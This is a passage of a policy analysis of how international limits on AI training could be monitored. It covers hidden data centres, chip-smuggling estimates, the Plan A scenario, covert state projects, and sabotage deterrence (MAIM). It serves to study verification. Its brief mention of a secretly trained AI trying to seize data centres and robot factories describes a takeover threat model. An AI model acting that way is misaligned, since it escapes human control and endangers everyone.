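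Teague and colleagues think underground sites, or data centres disguised as factories, are more likely hiding places, because workers could reach the equipment and deliveries would look routine. Monitors can use ground sensors to listen for digging or the vibration of cooling machinery, but the sensors have to be near the site, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country.

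Construction generally leaves more visible traces than operation. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site takes about two years to build, which would give monitors many chances to notice it. But a state that planned to cheat could build before signing the agreement, or convert an old factory.

### How long the monitors have

Finding a site is useful only if it happens soon enough. If a hidden site gets 40% of full speed out of its chips, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP a day. The table shows how long such a site, and one with ten times as many chips, would take to reach four FLOP totals.

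| Size of training run | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10^25 FLOP | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10^27 FLOP | 8 years | 290 days |

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a cap on total FLOP. MIRI's is 10^24, another is 10^25, and two are 10^27. A state with 10,000 hidden H100-equivalents would need three days to exceed the 10^24 cap and eight years to exceed the 10^27 caps.

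Suppose monitors have a 10% chance each month of finding the smaller site. They would almost always find it before the end of a 10^27 run. The chance falls to 63% for a 10^26 run, about 10% for a 10^25 run and 1% for a 10^24 run. If the cheater would lose as much by being caught as it would gain by succeeding, these monitors would deter a 10^26 run but not a 10^25 run.

A larger site is easier to find but finishes a training run sooner. Even if monitors had a 30% chance each month of finding a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, they would interrupt a 10^26 FLOP run only 29% of the time. A cheat facing those odds would do better with the larger site.

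A stricter limit may therefore leave monitors almost no time to catch a run before it breaks the limit. Evidence that arrives after the developers have copied the model is, in Daley's words, "information, not a warning". *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) explains why the delay matters so much. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few can run it. The largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a single disk, so no state could prove that it had deleted every copy.

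The monitors have more time than the table suggests, because they may find the site before training starts. With the same 10% monthly chance, they have a 72% chance of finding it during a year of construction, however short the training run. This helps only if construction begins after they start looking.

Detection soon after a breach can still be timely, because a run slightly above 10^24 FLOP would give a state little that it could not download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says the largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP. A cheat with 10,000 H100-equivalents and today's methods would need at least 290 days to match those runs, whether the legal limit was 10^24 or 10^25 FLOP. Under the lower limit, all but the first few of those days would be illegal, so monitors who found the site would have grounds to act at almost any point.

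### Why the same site can do more each year

That margin shrinks as developers learn to reach the same capability with less computation. They find better algorithms and, perhaps more importantly, better training data. They can also train a small model to imitate a larger one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of an earlier model, BERT, for 3% of the computation. A covert project could also distil existing models, including any it could download legally.

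Estimates of the speed of this progress vary widely. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, gives a best guess that the computation needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of twofold to sixfold. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found rates from twofold to 400-fold, with a median of about tenfold, and calls its method "quite unreliable". Companies rarely publish how much computation they use, so each estimate is based on only a few models.

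MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives some of the highest estimates of algorithmic progress, 16-fold to 60-fold a year for 2023 to 2025. It measures how quickly the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls. This may be the most relevant measure for hidden sites, because a covert project could seriously damage an agreement just by catching up.

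If the compute needed for a given training run fell tenfold a year, a run that needs 10,000 H100-equivalents for 290 days today would need 1,000 for the same 290 days next year and 100 the year after. In two years, a violator could move from a building with rows of cooling towers to a shipping container. With the original 10,000, the run would take 29 days next year and about three the year after. If the compute needed halved each year instead, the same hundredfold reduction would take more than six years.

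Barnett explains that a fixed threshold fails in two ways as training a dangerous model comes to require less computation. Developers at monitored sites could eventually train such a model without exceeding the threshold, and others could train one on clusters too small for the agreement to cover. Negotiators can lower the threshold to deal with the first problem, but monitors then have to look for smaller hidden sites, the task Koopmanschap and Barten expect to fail first.

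The computation needed to reach a given capability might fall more slowly under an agreement. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress came from the growth of training runs, because some innovations save more computation in larger runs. In its experiments, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used 6 times less computation than an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. If the growth of training runs is the main cause of the progress, a cap on training would also slow it. But the experiments went no higher than 10^18 FLOP, a hundred million times smaller than a leading run, and the explanation does not account for gains from better data.

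Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months would need some restriction on AI research, like the ban in MIRI's draft. Few people can advance frontier AI, so a government might find it hard to recruit them secretly. But interviews with human researchers would reveal little once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### People who know

When a site is too small to stand out from above, monitors depend on people who know about it. Nuclear inspectors already rely partly on voluntary tips from national intelligence agencies when they search for undeclared facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

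Intelligence agencies could watch for unusual hiring, chip rentals or payments. Wasil and colleagues suggest comparing a region's imports of AI chips with the needs of its declared sites. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes fake offers of illegal work to catch researchers willing to join a covert project or chip owners willing to sell to one. It also concludes that secret AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because the research needs relatively few chips and data centres, and little else about it leaves much physical trace.

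Scher and colleagues point out that people working on a covert project may themselves be afraid of what it could produce, which would give them a reason to report it. Rewards can also encourage people to report. Under an American programme for reporting financial crime, whistleblowers receive 10 to 30% of the penalties. Three people who had reported the bank Merrill Lynch for misusing customers' money shared $83 million after the bank agreed in 2016 to pay $415 million to settle the case.

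That programme relies on a government that wants the information, but staff on a covert state project would have reason to fear their government. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* therefore suggests anonymous channels, and asylum for whistleblowers and their families. A state could still cut its staff off from outsiders, and Wasil and colleagues recommend regular in-person interviews to make that harder. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how effective whistleblower programmes are, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

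The chance that someone reports the project depends heavily on the number of insiders. If each has a 1% chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report within a year is 87% with 200 insiders and 18% with 20. A government that chose its staff for their loyalty would lower these chances, and smaller sites need fewer people. Spreading the training run over many small sites would hide each one better but involve more technicians, as MIRI points out.

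A short training run also leaves little time for anyone to report it. Over 29 days, the same 200 people would have only a 15% chance of producing a report. Past defectors such as the Soviet scientist Pasechnik and Saddam's son-in-law Kamil came forward only years after the secret work began. The most useful sources for monitoring a training limit would be people who learn of a site long before it starts training, such as the brokers who buy its chips and the electricians who wire the building.

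## Plan A and chip smuggling: how much computing power could be hidden

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but black-market brokers have supplied Chinese buyers anyway. Because the export controls are one country's policy and not an international agreement, they are an imperfect guide to how a training limit would fare. The smuggling does give some idea of how many chips can go missing when profits are large and few officials are looking for them.

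### Counting smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% chance that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock, roughly a third of China's, and about as much computing power as xAI, a leading American AI company, had at the time.

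The estimate combines two calculations, one of the chips diverted from the legal supply chain and one of the chips resold in China. The two numbers should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to leave the supply chain and then reach a buyer.

Epoch AI estimated diversion by adding up the allegations in indictments and news reports, which come to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for almost 90% of that. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company that sent them on to China. In the other, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI discounts the total because courts have not yet tested most of the allegations and some of the chips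 may never have reached China.

It then has to allow for undetected smuggling. Its central guess is that 25% of smuggling is detected, partly because studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud suggest detection rates of 25% and 33%. But it considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible, and the choice of rate affects the result more than anything else in the calculation. If 150,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents really arrived, the total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80%, 600,000 at 25%, and 1.5 million at 10%.

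To estimate resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China (between 38 and 150 in 2024) by the number of chips each sells in a year (between about 200 and 12,000), then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. The middle estimate is 700,000, compared with 530,000 for diversion. Combining the two estimates narrows the range, perhaps too much, because some cases are counted in both and both depend on what reporters found.

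*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), an earlier report from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is similar, at 169,000, but the two are only partly independent because Epoch AI borrowed much of its resale model from CNAS.

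C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, counted only what it could document. It found 56 restricted chips that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought over about six months, and 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that reached Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. At about $31,000 a chip, the price in the Supermicro case, those shipments would contain about 430 chips. Together, these chips come to about a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume, and the gap suggests that a search of public records finds only a small share of smuggled chips.

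### Why the smugglers were not deterred

One broker reportedly sold servers worth $180 million for $230 million, a gain of $50 million before expenses. CNAS calculates that several of the cases reported in 2024 could each have led to penalties of more than $200 million. If a smuggler always paid $200 million when caught, a 25% chance of being caught would cancel out the gain. Epoch AI's central guess at the detection rate is also 25%, so the potential penalties were roughly severe enough to offset the broker's gain.

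According to CNAS, smuggling American technology to China has rarely led to any penalty. If only one detected case in five were punished, the smuggler would have a 5% chance of a penalty and an expected gain of $40 million. The agency that enforces the export controls had about $55 million a year for the job, while three smuggling operations described in the press probably made about $140 million between them. Punishment was also slow. Prosecutors announced charges long after the government put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company.

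Tightening the rules seems to have made smuggling more attractive. In April 2025 the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. The Financial Times reported that smugglers then moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China in about three months. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. Newer and faster chips explain part of the increase, but a stricter ban also raises the gain from evading it, so enforcement that was barely adequate becomes inadequate. A training limit with a very low threshold would likewise make hidden chips more valuable.

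The companies and officials best placed to help had little reason to. Nvidia dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and said there was no evidence of diversion, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours strict controls. Selling the banned chips is legal inside China. Local authorities in Xinjiang and Qinghai approved 39 data centres whose developers planned to install more than 115,000 restricted Nvidia chips, as Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reported.

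### What would change if China had agreed

If China joined an agreement, Chinese police could close down the resellers, and American inspectors could ask to see the data centres. Companies that now buy from brokers could instead use chips legally at monitored sites. China would also have something to lose if investigators exposed a smuggler, which it doesn't now, because the export controls deny it the best chips however well it behaves. Iraq similarly thought its sanctions would stay in place whether or not it complied.

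The remaining form of cheating, diversion by a government, would be harder to detect, however. Private smugglers have to advertise. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and brokers have talked to American reporters. A government diverting chips to its own covert project would not need to advertise, and it would control the customs service and the company registers. There would be almost no resales for Epoch AI's calculation to count. The detection rate for smugglers is therefore a poor guide to how often governments would be caught.

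Chips that had already been smuggled would be a further problem, because a manufacturer's records show who first bought a chip. Some chips now in China are therefore recorded as being in Malaysia or Singapore. CNAS recommends that exporters report every later transfer of a controlled chip, and that chip designers add software that lets owners prove that a chip is not in a particular place. The United States could require both today for chips it allows to be exported. With China's cooperation, the two countries could extend both requirements to chips inside China.

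### A deal that allows a lot

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario of how such an agreement might work. The group calls its proposal Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down when their developers are about a year away from superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040.

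The two governments take joint control of new chips, locate the existing ones, and put nearly all of them in data centres that the other side can audit. Companies there must publish their research and may keep training larger models, below a ceiling on capabilities that both governments raise together. If one country breaks the deal, the other can destroy its data centres.

Plan A is therefore far more permissive than MIRI's draft, which would cap training runs below the size of existing models. The AI Futures Project argues that monitors would not need to find every hidden chip, and it does not claim that they could.

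### How the estimate is built

A supplement to the scenario examines how much computing power China could hide. It assumes that the Chinese government starts diverting chips a year before the deal begins, and that it is as competent at hiding them as the other government is at looking for them. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that most chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to conceal, and that the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead monitors to most of the rest. Because new chips would be under joint control, a covert project would have to rely mainly on chips diverted before the deal.

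On these assumptions, the supplement gives an 80% chance that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The median amount diverted is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the scenario's example, China hides a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents under a hydroelectric dam. There are about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029, roughly half of them used for AI research and development.

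In 2029, the range of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's stock would be 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Past smuggling alone could put China in that range, since the 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates would be 0.33% of the stock if they were all still working. Many would probably have worn out by then, but China could also divert chips it had bought legally or made itself. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the Chinese technology policy newsletter ChinaTalk, puts the total computing power available to China at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

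Smugglers have already moved about 3% of the world's stock, while the supplement estimates that a government would hide at most about half that share. Smuggling was easier because the chips only had to disappear from American records, and Chinese companies could then run them in ordinary data centres. A covert project would also have to hide its chips from satellites and inspectors for years. By one figure from the work on hidden buildings, 500,000 H100-equivalents would fill at least five sites of the largest size that Koopmanschap and Barten thought monitors might miss.

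Three of the assumptions probably make the estimate too low. The enforcement of export controls suggests that the United States may not be as competent as the estimate assumes. A government might begin diverting chips more than a year ahead, particularly if the negotiations were long and public. And a lot of evidence could fall short of "unambiguous." If inspectors found 50,000 chips missing from a company's books, as Bloomberg did with Megaspeed, the United States would have to decide whether the cause was a covert project, commercial smuggling or poor bookkeeping.

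### Too small to catch up

For cheating to succeed, a covert project has to stay hidden and make progress fast enough to matter. In its worked example, the AI Futures Project puts the chance of doing both at less than 10% and concludes that the attempt would not be worthwhile.

The AI Futures Project elsewhere uses the figure that ten times as much computing power makes progress at this stage about five times faster, which allows a rough estimate of how long it would take. Suppose that a tenth of the computing power likewise makes progress about five times slower, and that open developers could get from the pause to superintelligence in a year with 100 million H100-equivalents.

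| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time for the same work |
|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 0.25% | About 40 years |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | About 19 years |
| 3 million | 1.5% | About 12 years |

The last row is close to Alexander's summary of the plan, which assumes that 1.5% of the chips stay hidden and that a covert project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so his summary is not an independent check. When a reader asked why the example project takes until about 2044 to do a year's work, the AI Futures Project likewise answered that the project has far less computing power. The project still takes much less than the 40 years in the table, probably in part because it can use the algorithms that everyone else publishes.

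The open projects also keep advancing. In Plan A, the world's stock of chips grows about a hundredfold by 2033, while the covert project's stock wears out. Even if the covert project trained a model as good as the best human experts, its rivals would have similar models and far more chips to run them on.

This changes the cheat's sum. Let s be the chance that a covert project that stays hidden gets far enough to pay off. Cheating then does not pay when

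p ≥ sG/(sG + L).

With G = 9 and L = 1, monitors need a 90% chance of detection if a hidden project is certain to succeed. If the project's chance of success, s, is 10%, they need 47%, and if s is 1%, they need 8%. So a limit that allows a lot of open development can be stable with monitoring that would be too weak for a stricter limit.

A project with a 10% chance of victory and a 50% chance of being caught is worth attempting if its government values victory at more than five times what it would lose by being caught. Plan A makes that loss very large, because a cheating government could lose its data centres, but some governments might value lasting military dominance even more.

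A reader of the scenario objected that China would win either way, since signing the deal slows the United States even if China's covert project fails. But China would also get that benefit by complying, and cheating would put it at risk. The slowdown is therefore a reason for China to sign, but not to cheat unless it expects the deal to collapse anyway and so has little to lose.

### The same chips under a ban

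The argument reverses if the agreement bans nearly all AI development, as in the full shutdown that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S. In reply to a reader who wanted governments to go further and dismantle the chip industry, the AI Futures Project said that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little under Plan A but might gain a lot under Plan S. It imagined a scenario in which the world is still arguing in 2040 over how to restart AI development. By then, a covert project has spent ten years improving its algorithms, has cut the computation it needs by a factor of ten or a hundred, and is a few years from fully automating AI research.

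A shutdown freezes open development, so a hidden project would need to beat only what existed when the ban began. A stock of 500,000 H100-equivalents, 1/400 of all chips in Plan A, would then be the largest AI project in the world. It would pass MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP in under 90 minutes. The value of s would be much higher, so the monitors would have to be correspondingly better.

The reader who proposed dismantling the industry was not convinced. This reader argued that two governments that had blown up their own chip factories would probably be too frightened of AI to cheat, and put the chance that spies would find a covert project at over 70%. The hidden chips would wear out within about five years, and no replacements would be for sale. Even a successful project would need to build robots, factories and weapons to use its advantage, and these would be easy to notice in a world without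 advanced computing. Under Plan A, by contrast, a secretly trained AI could try to take over some of the huge data centres and robot factories that already existed.

These are good points, and chip wear in particular could end a slow project before it succeeded. But the first point assumes that governments will stay afraid. A shutdown might have to hold for decades, under leaders who took no part in the original decision, and a government that stopped believing in the danger would face very little competition. The AI Futures Project has modeled both AI progress and hidden sites, and still says it is not obvious which approach would be safer against covert projects.

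### Algorithms that reach the covert project

A drawback of Plan A's requirement to publish research is that a covert project can read it too. For example, in the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. Because the work is published, foreign regulators notice at once, and after an argument between the two presidents, both countries ban the technique. The ban binds only the monitored companies, so a covert project would know about the technique and have no reason to obey the ban.

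The AI Futures Project accepts this and tries to limit the damage. Companies would improve their models mainly by using more chips, which a covert project cannot copy. When they improved their software, regulators would steer them towards methods that are hard to transfer, such as algorithms that work well only at very large scale or on a particular kind of chip. Publishing everything should also give companies less reason to invest in new algorithms, since rivals could use them straight away. However, one of the scenario's authors has conceded that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from regulation.

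This analysis depends on computing power remaining the bottleneck. By one common estimate, the human brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, roughly the speed of a single H100. If somebody found a way to learn as efficiently as a brain does, 500,000 chips would no longer be a small amount of computing power, and the long waits in the table above would no longer be useful estimates.

Some critics would therefore restrict publication instead, and place American and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories. This would help against small groups and other countries. But another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* pointed out that both governments would then know the most dangerous algorithms, and they are the two parties best able to hide chips to run them on.

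### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, thinks that Plan A gives too much weight to hidden chips and too little to declared ones. In *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, he compares the growing stock of chips to firewood piling up inside a city while its people hold back a fire at the gates. The stock grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the rule that ten times the computing power means five times the speed, a race to superintelligence would be 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033 and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. A race that might have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

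Monitors would also need to detect violations much faster. They would have a decade to find a covert project with 500,000 chips, but perhaps a few days to notice forbidden work at a declared data centre. Published but banned algorithms would add to the danger, because a cheat could start using them all at once. Davidson doubts that the other side could detect a violation and destroy the cheat's data centres in time, or that it would be willing to when its own would be destroyed in return. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, another critique, adds that radar gives clear warning of a missile launch, whereas experts might disagree about whether an AI project had crossed the line.

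A larger declared stock would also make it easier to replenish a hidden one. If the declared stock grew a hundredfold, from 200 million H100-equivalents to 20 billion, diverting one in ten thousand would add 2 million to the hidden stock, more than the supplement's median for the original diversion. Monitors would have to track chips much more strictly than at the start just to keep a covert project from growing.

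Davidson suggests starting the other way round, with governments halting construction of chip factories and data centres and letting AI improve slowly through better software. If the agreement then failed, the race would be slower. Governments could also add chips later if they needed to, but would find it very hard to give up chips they had already built. The drawback is that better software, unlike hardware, can leak to a covert project. Davidson would rely on tighter security and on software designed to run badly on a covert project's chips, but says he is not sure which approach is safer.

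Plan A can tolerate a few hundred thousand hidden chips but needs very fast detection at declared sites. Davidson's version gives monitors more time at declared sites, but each hidden chip becomes more useful as software improves, so monitors must search better for undeclared chips.

In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, the AI Futures Project says that it remains substantially uncertain about its estimates and that team members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario. It hopes two technologies will help: auditing by AI systems that can search a country's records without revealing them, and reliable lie detectors for officials and engineers. In the scenario, these make both governments very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists. Without them, the AI Futures Project still thinks monitors would very probably find a project with 500,000 H100-equivalents,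 but it is less sure.

It argues more confidently that starting the limit early helps. A covert project that begins while AI still needs human researchers has a lot of work to do with few chips. If the project begins after AI has started to automate its own development, AI could do much of that work, making the same hidden chips far more dangerous.

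## Threatened sabotage: deterrence without an agreement

Under Plan A, either country may destroy the other's data centres if the other breaks the deal. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that states would make similar threats without any deal. They expect great powers to sabotage a rival's project before it produces superintelligence, because the rival might use it to dominate everybody else or might lose control of it. A government that foresees this has less reason to start such a project. They call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which an attack by either side would bring devastating retaliation.

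Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to stop a project before it succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

MAIM is partly a prediction and partly a policy. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to agree on an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage and open cyberattacks to bombing, so that no state misreads a rival's move. They recommend building data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill few people, and not hardening them. They cite as one precedent the ABM Treaty, which deliberately kept the superpowers vulnerable to each other's missiles.

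### What the threat requires

The threat of sabotage deters a government only if the government expects its rivals to notice the project, recognise it as dangerous, work out who is behind it, act before it succeeds, and accept the risks of acting. If each step has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have succeeded, all five succeed about 33% of the time. By the cheat's sum, a 33% chance is enough to deter the government only if it would lose at least twice as much from sabotage as it would gain from success.

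Three RAND analysts, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, objected that a state loses about as much by halting its own AI development as it would if a rival wrecked the programme. A state that raced and was caught would then be little worse off than one that held back. Iklé had the same worry about responses that only restored the balance.

Sabotage may also fail to stop the project. David Abecassis writes in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can restore a saved copy of a model if somebody tampers with its training. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese sabotage slowed both countries' projects but never stopped them. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for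 months or years. They also think the threat is useful even if it only slows a determined rival, which would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

Hendrycks and Khoja say MAIM does not depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage deters a state whether or not it could identify the saboteur. This is true of the damage, but they also expect states to use early, limited attacks to warn a rival that it has crossed a line, and the rival may mistake an anonymous attack for a hardware fault. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the RAND analyst Karl Mueller points out that a state is hard to deter with threats of retaliation if it expects its sabotage to stay hidden, so it has less reason to make sure that its target deserves to be attacked.

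The last requirement is that a government be willing to carry out its threat. Western governments took years to respond effectively to Soviet treaty violations, and attacking a nuclear power's data centres would be a much harder decision. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt that either the United States or China would go to war over a rival's "ostensibly harmless activity", particularly while policymakers dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. But they think a government might risk nuclear war, as Kennedy's did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba, if a rival's AI systems were visibly and rapidly improving themselves.

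For one version of the argument, Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, estimates a 70% chance that China would expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60% chance that China would then carry out attacks that delayed American development by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States would then back down. Together these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works as described. The figures are one analyst's guesses, but they show that a threat can be unlikely to work even if each step is more likely than not.

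### The observability objection

Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that the United States and China cannot see each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be safe. Spies and satellites mostly track chips, computing power and data centres, but progress may come from better algorithms, better model designs or more efficient use of data. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with what it achieved for its cost. R1 competed with American models but did not far surpass them, so it is better evidence that intelligence agencies can miss an advance than that a decisive one could arrive without warning.

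Arnold adds that a breakthrough could outpace the agencies watching for it, and that at least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites. Each government would also try to mislead the other about its progress. Spying can raise tensions too, because a state that learns how close its rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it.

Poor observation leads to two kinds of error. A state may miss a real project until its rival is too powerful to resist. Or it may see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack.

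Even a state with good spies would have to decide what counts as dangerous. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research without human involvement. Abecassis replies that automation will increase smoothly, so a state could approach the line in small steps that never seem to justify an attack. Developers also struggle to predict a new model's abilities, which can keep growing after training. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrast this uncertainty with a nuclear attack, which would be unmistakable.

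Hendrycks and Khoja respond that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also think a red line need not be exact to deter. The United States has never specified how destructive a cyberattack would have to be to provoke a nuclear response, yet no rival has taken down its power grid. They say most projections put months to years between full automation of AI research and superintelligence, which would leave time to act.

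The comparison with the power grid is weaker than it looks, because a government knows whether it is attacking a power grid but may not know whether its rival regards a new data centre as a bid for dominance. The point about races in general is fair, but MAIM would make sabotage an accepted response to evidence that both sides agree is poor. Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That line would be easier to monitor, but it would also rule out much harmless AI development.

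### False alarms and the choice of response

Suppose that intelligence agencies examine 1,000 suspected projects, of which 50 are real violations. They catch 80% of the violations, or 40, and wrongly flag 5% of the 950 innocent projects, or about 48. Only 40 of the 88 flagged projects are violations, so an accusation would be wrong slightly more often than right.

Whether 46% is high enough depends on how the accuser plans to respond. Let H be the harm from acting against an innocent project, and K the harm from failing to act against a real violation. If the response would stop a real violation, acting makes sense when the probability of a violation is at least H/(H + K). The ratios in the table are invented.

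| Response | H compared with K | Probability of a violation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Extra inspection | One twentieth | 5% |
| Demand to suspend work for a month | One quarter | 20% |
| Covert cyberattack | Equal | 50% |
| Missile strike on a nuclear-armed state | Nine times | 90% |

At a 46% probability, an inspection is clearly worthwhile and a temporary suspension is reasonable, but a covert cyberattack is not quite justified and a missile strike would be reckless. However, a government that thinks a rival's superintelligence would destroy it may believe that K is nine times H, in which case even a 10% probability seems enough to justify an attack. MAIM needs governments to be this frightened, because otherwise nobody would believe that they would attack a nuclear power, but the same fear makes a mistaken attack more likely.

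Catching all 50 violations would raise the share of flagged projects that were violations only from 46% to 51%. If the agencies instead cut the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.5%, that share would rise to 89%. Common technical standards could help reduce false alarms. In the same RAND collection, Vaynman and Volpe propose a "cartel" of leading states and companies that would give military AI systems distinct hardware or other markers, so that observers could tell them from civilian ones.

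The agencies could also check every flagged project a second time. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 93% of the projects flagged by both are violations, enough for any response in the table. However, the two checks together would catch only 64% of violations. Evidence about AI projects also often goes wrong for a shared reason. In Arnold's example, customs records, satellite images and electricity use would all suggest a race, because China really would be gathering chips. If the second check also flagged half of the innocent projects that the first had flagged, only about 57% of the projects flagged by both would be violations.

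The accuser's prior suspicion matters too. If a government believes that 50% of suspected projects are violations, rather than 5%, it will conclude from a single flag that its accusation is 94% likely to be right, and the same evidence will now seem to justify a missile strike. American intelligence agencies started from a similarly strong presumption about Iraq.

An agreement gives governments an easy way to follow up weak evidence. Under MIRI's draft, for example, a state could request an inspection within 24 hours. Without an agreement, it can ask questions or spy more, but it has no right to an inspection. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis calls this circular, since a state cannot make a convincing threat about a line it cannot monitor, and it needs the inspections to monitor it. The state could threaten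 something else, such as the rival's other industries, but that would be blackmail, and the rival would have reason to resist. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments will not build verification without a strong motive, and that mutual vulnerability would give them one. That seems a plausible reason for them to start negotiating, but they would have to rely on the threat without inspections until they reached an agreement.

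### Rushing and hiding

A state that complies with an agreement generally wants to be seen complying, but under MAIM even a harmless project can be in danger if rivals see it. Suppose that rivals assess such a project every three months, have a 5% chance of wrongly flagging it each time, and sabotage whatever they flag. Over two years, the project has about a 34% chance of being attacked. Its owners therefore have a reason to hide it, which makes it look more suspicious if rivals find it. With a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, the chance of an attack would be only about 4%, and openness would be much safer.

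A racing state could move underground, spread its training over many sites, or try to finish before its rivals were ready to act. Mazarr objects that a state that reaches superintelligence before anybody attacks it could then prevent the attack, so the threat gives states a reason to move faster. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that hardening a project would take enough time and money to slow the racer down, and would reveal its intentions. Their argument is convincing for a gigawatt data centre but less so for the smaller sites that satellites already struggle to find. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that deterrence by sabotage will be temporary, because better hardware and algorithms keep changing what a rival has to watch for. But it also warns that an unrestrained race would raise the risk of escalation.

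Better monitoring can reassure a leader that its rival is far behind, but it can also alarm the rival. If monitoring shows that the leader is six months from superintelligence, the rival knows it has six months to attack. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security would also have to be strong enough to keep models from terrorists, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. Both would be hard to achieve at once, because terrorists could exploit the same weaknesses as governments.

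### Restraint and resilience

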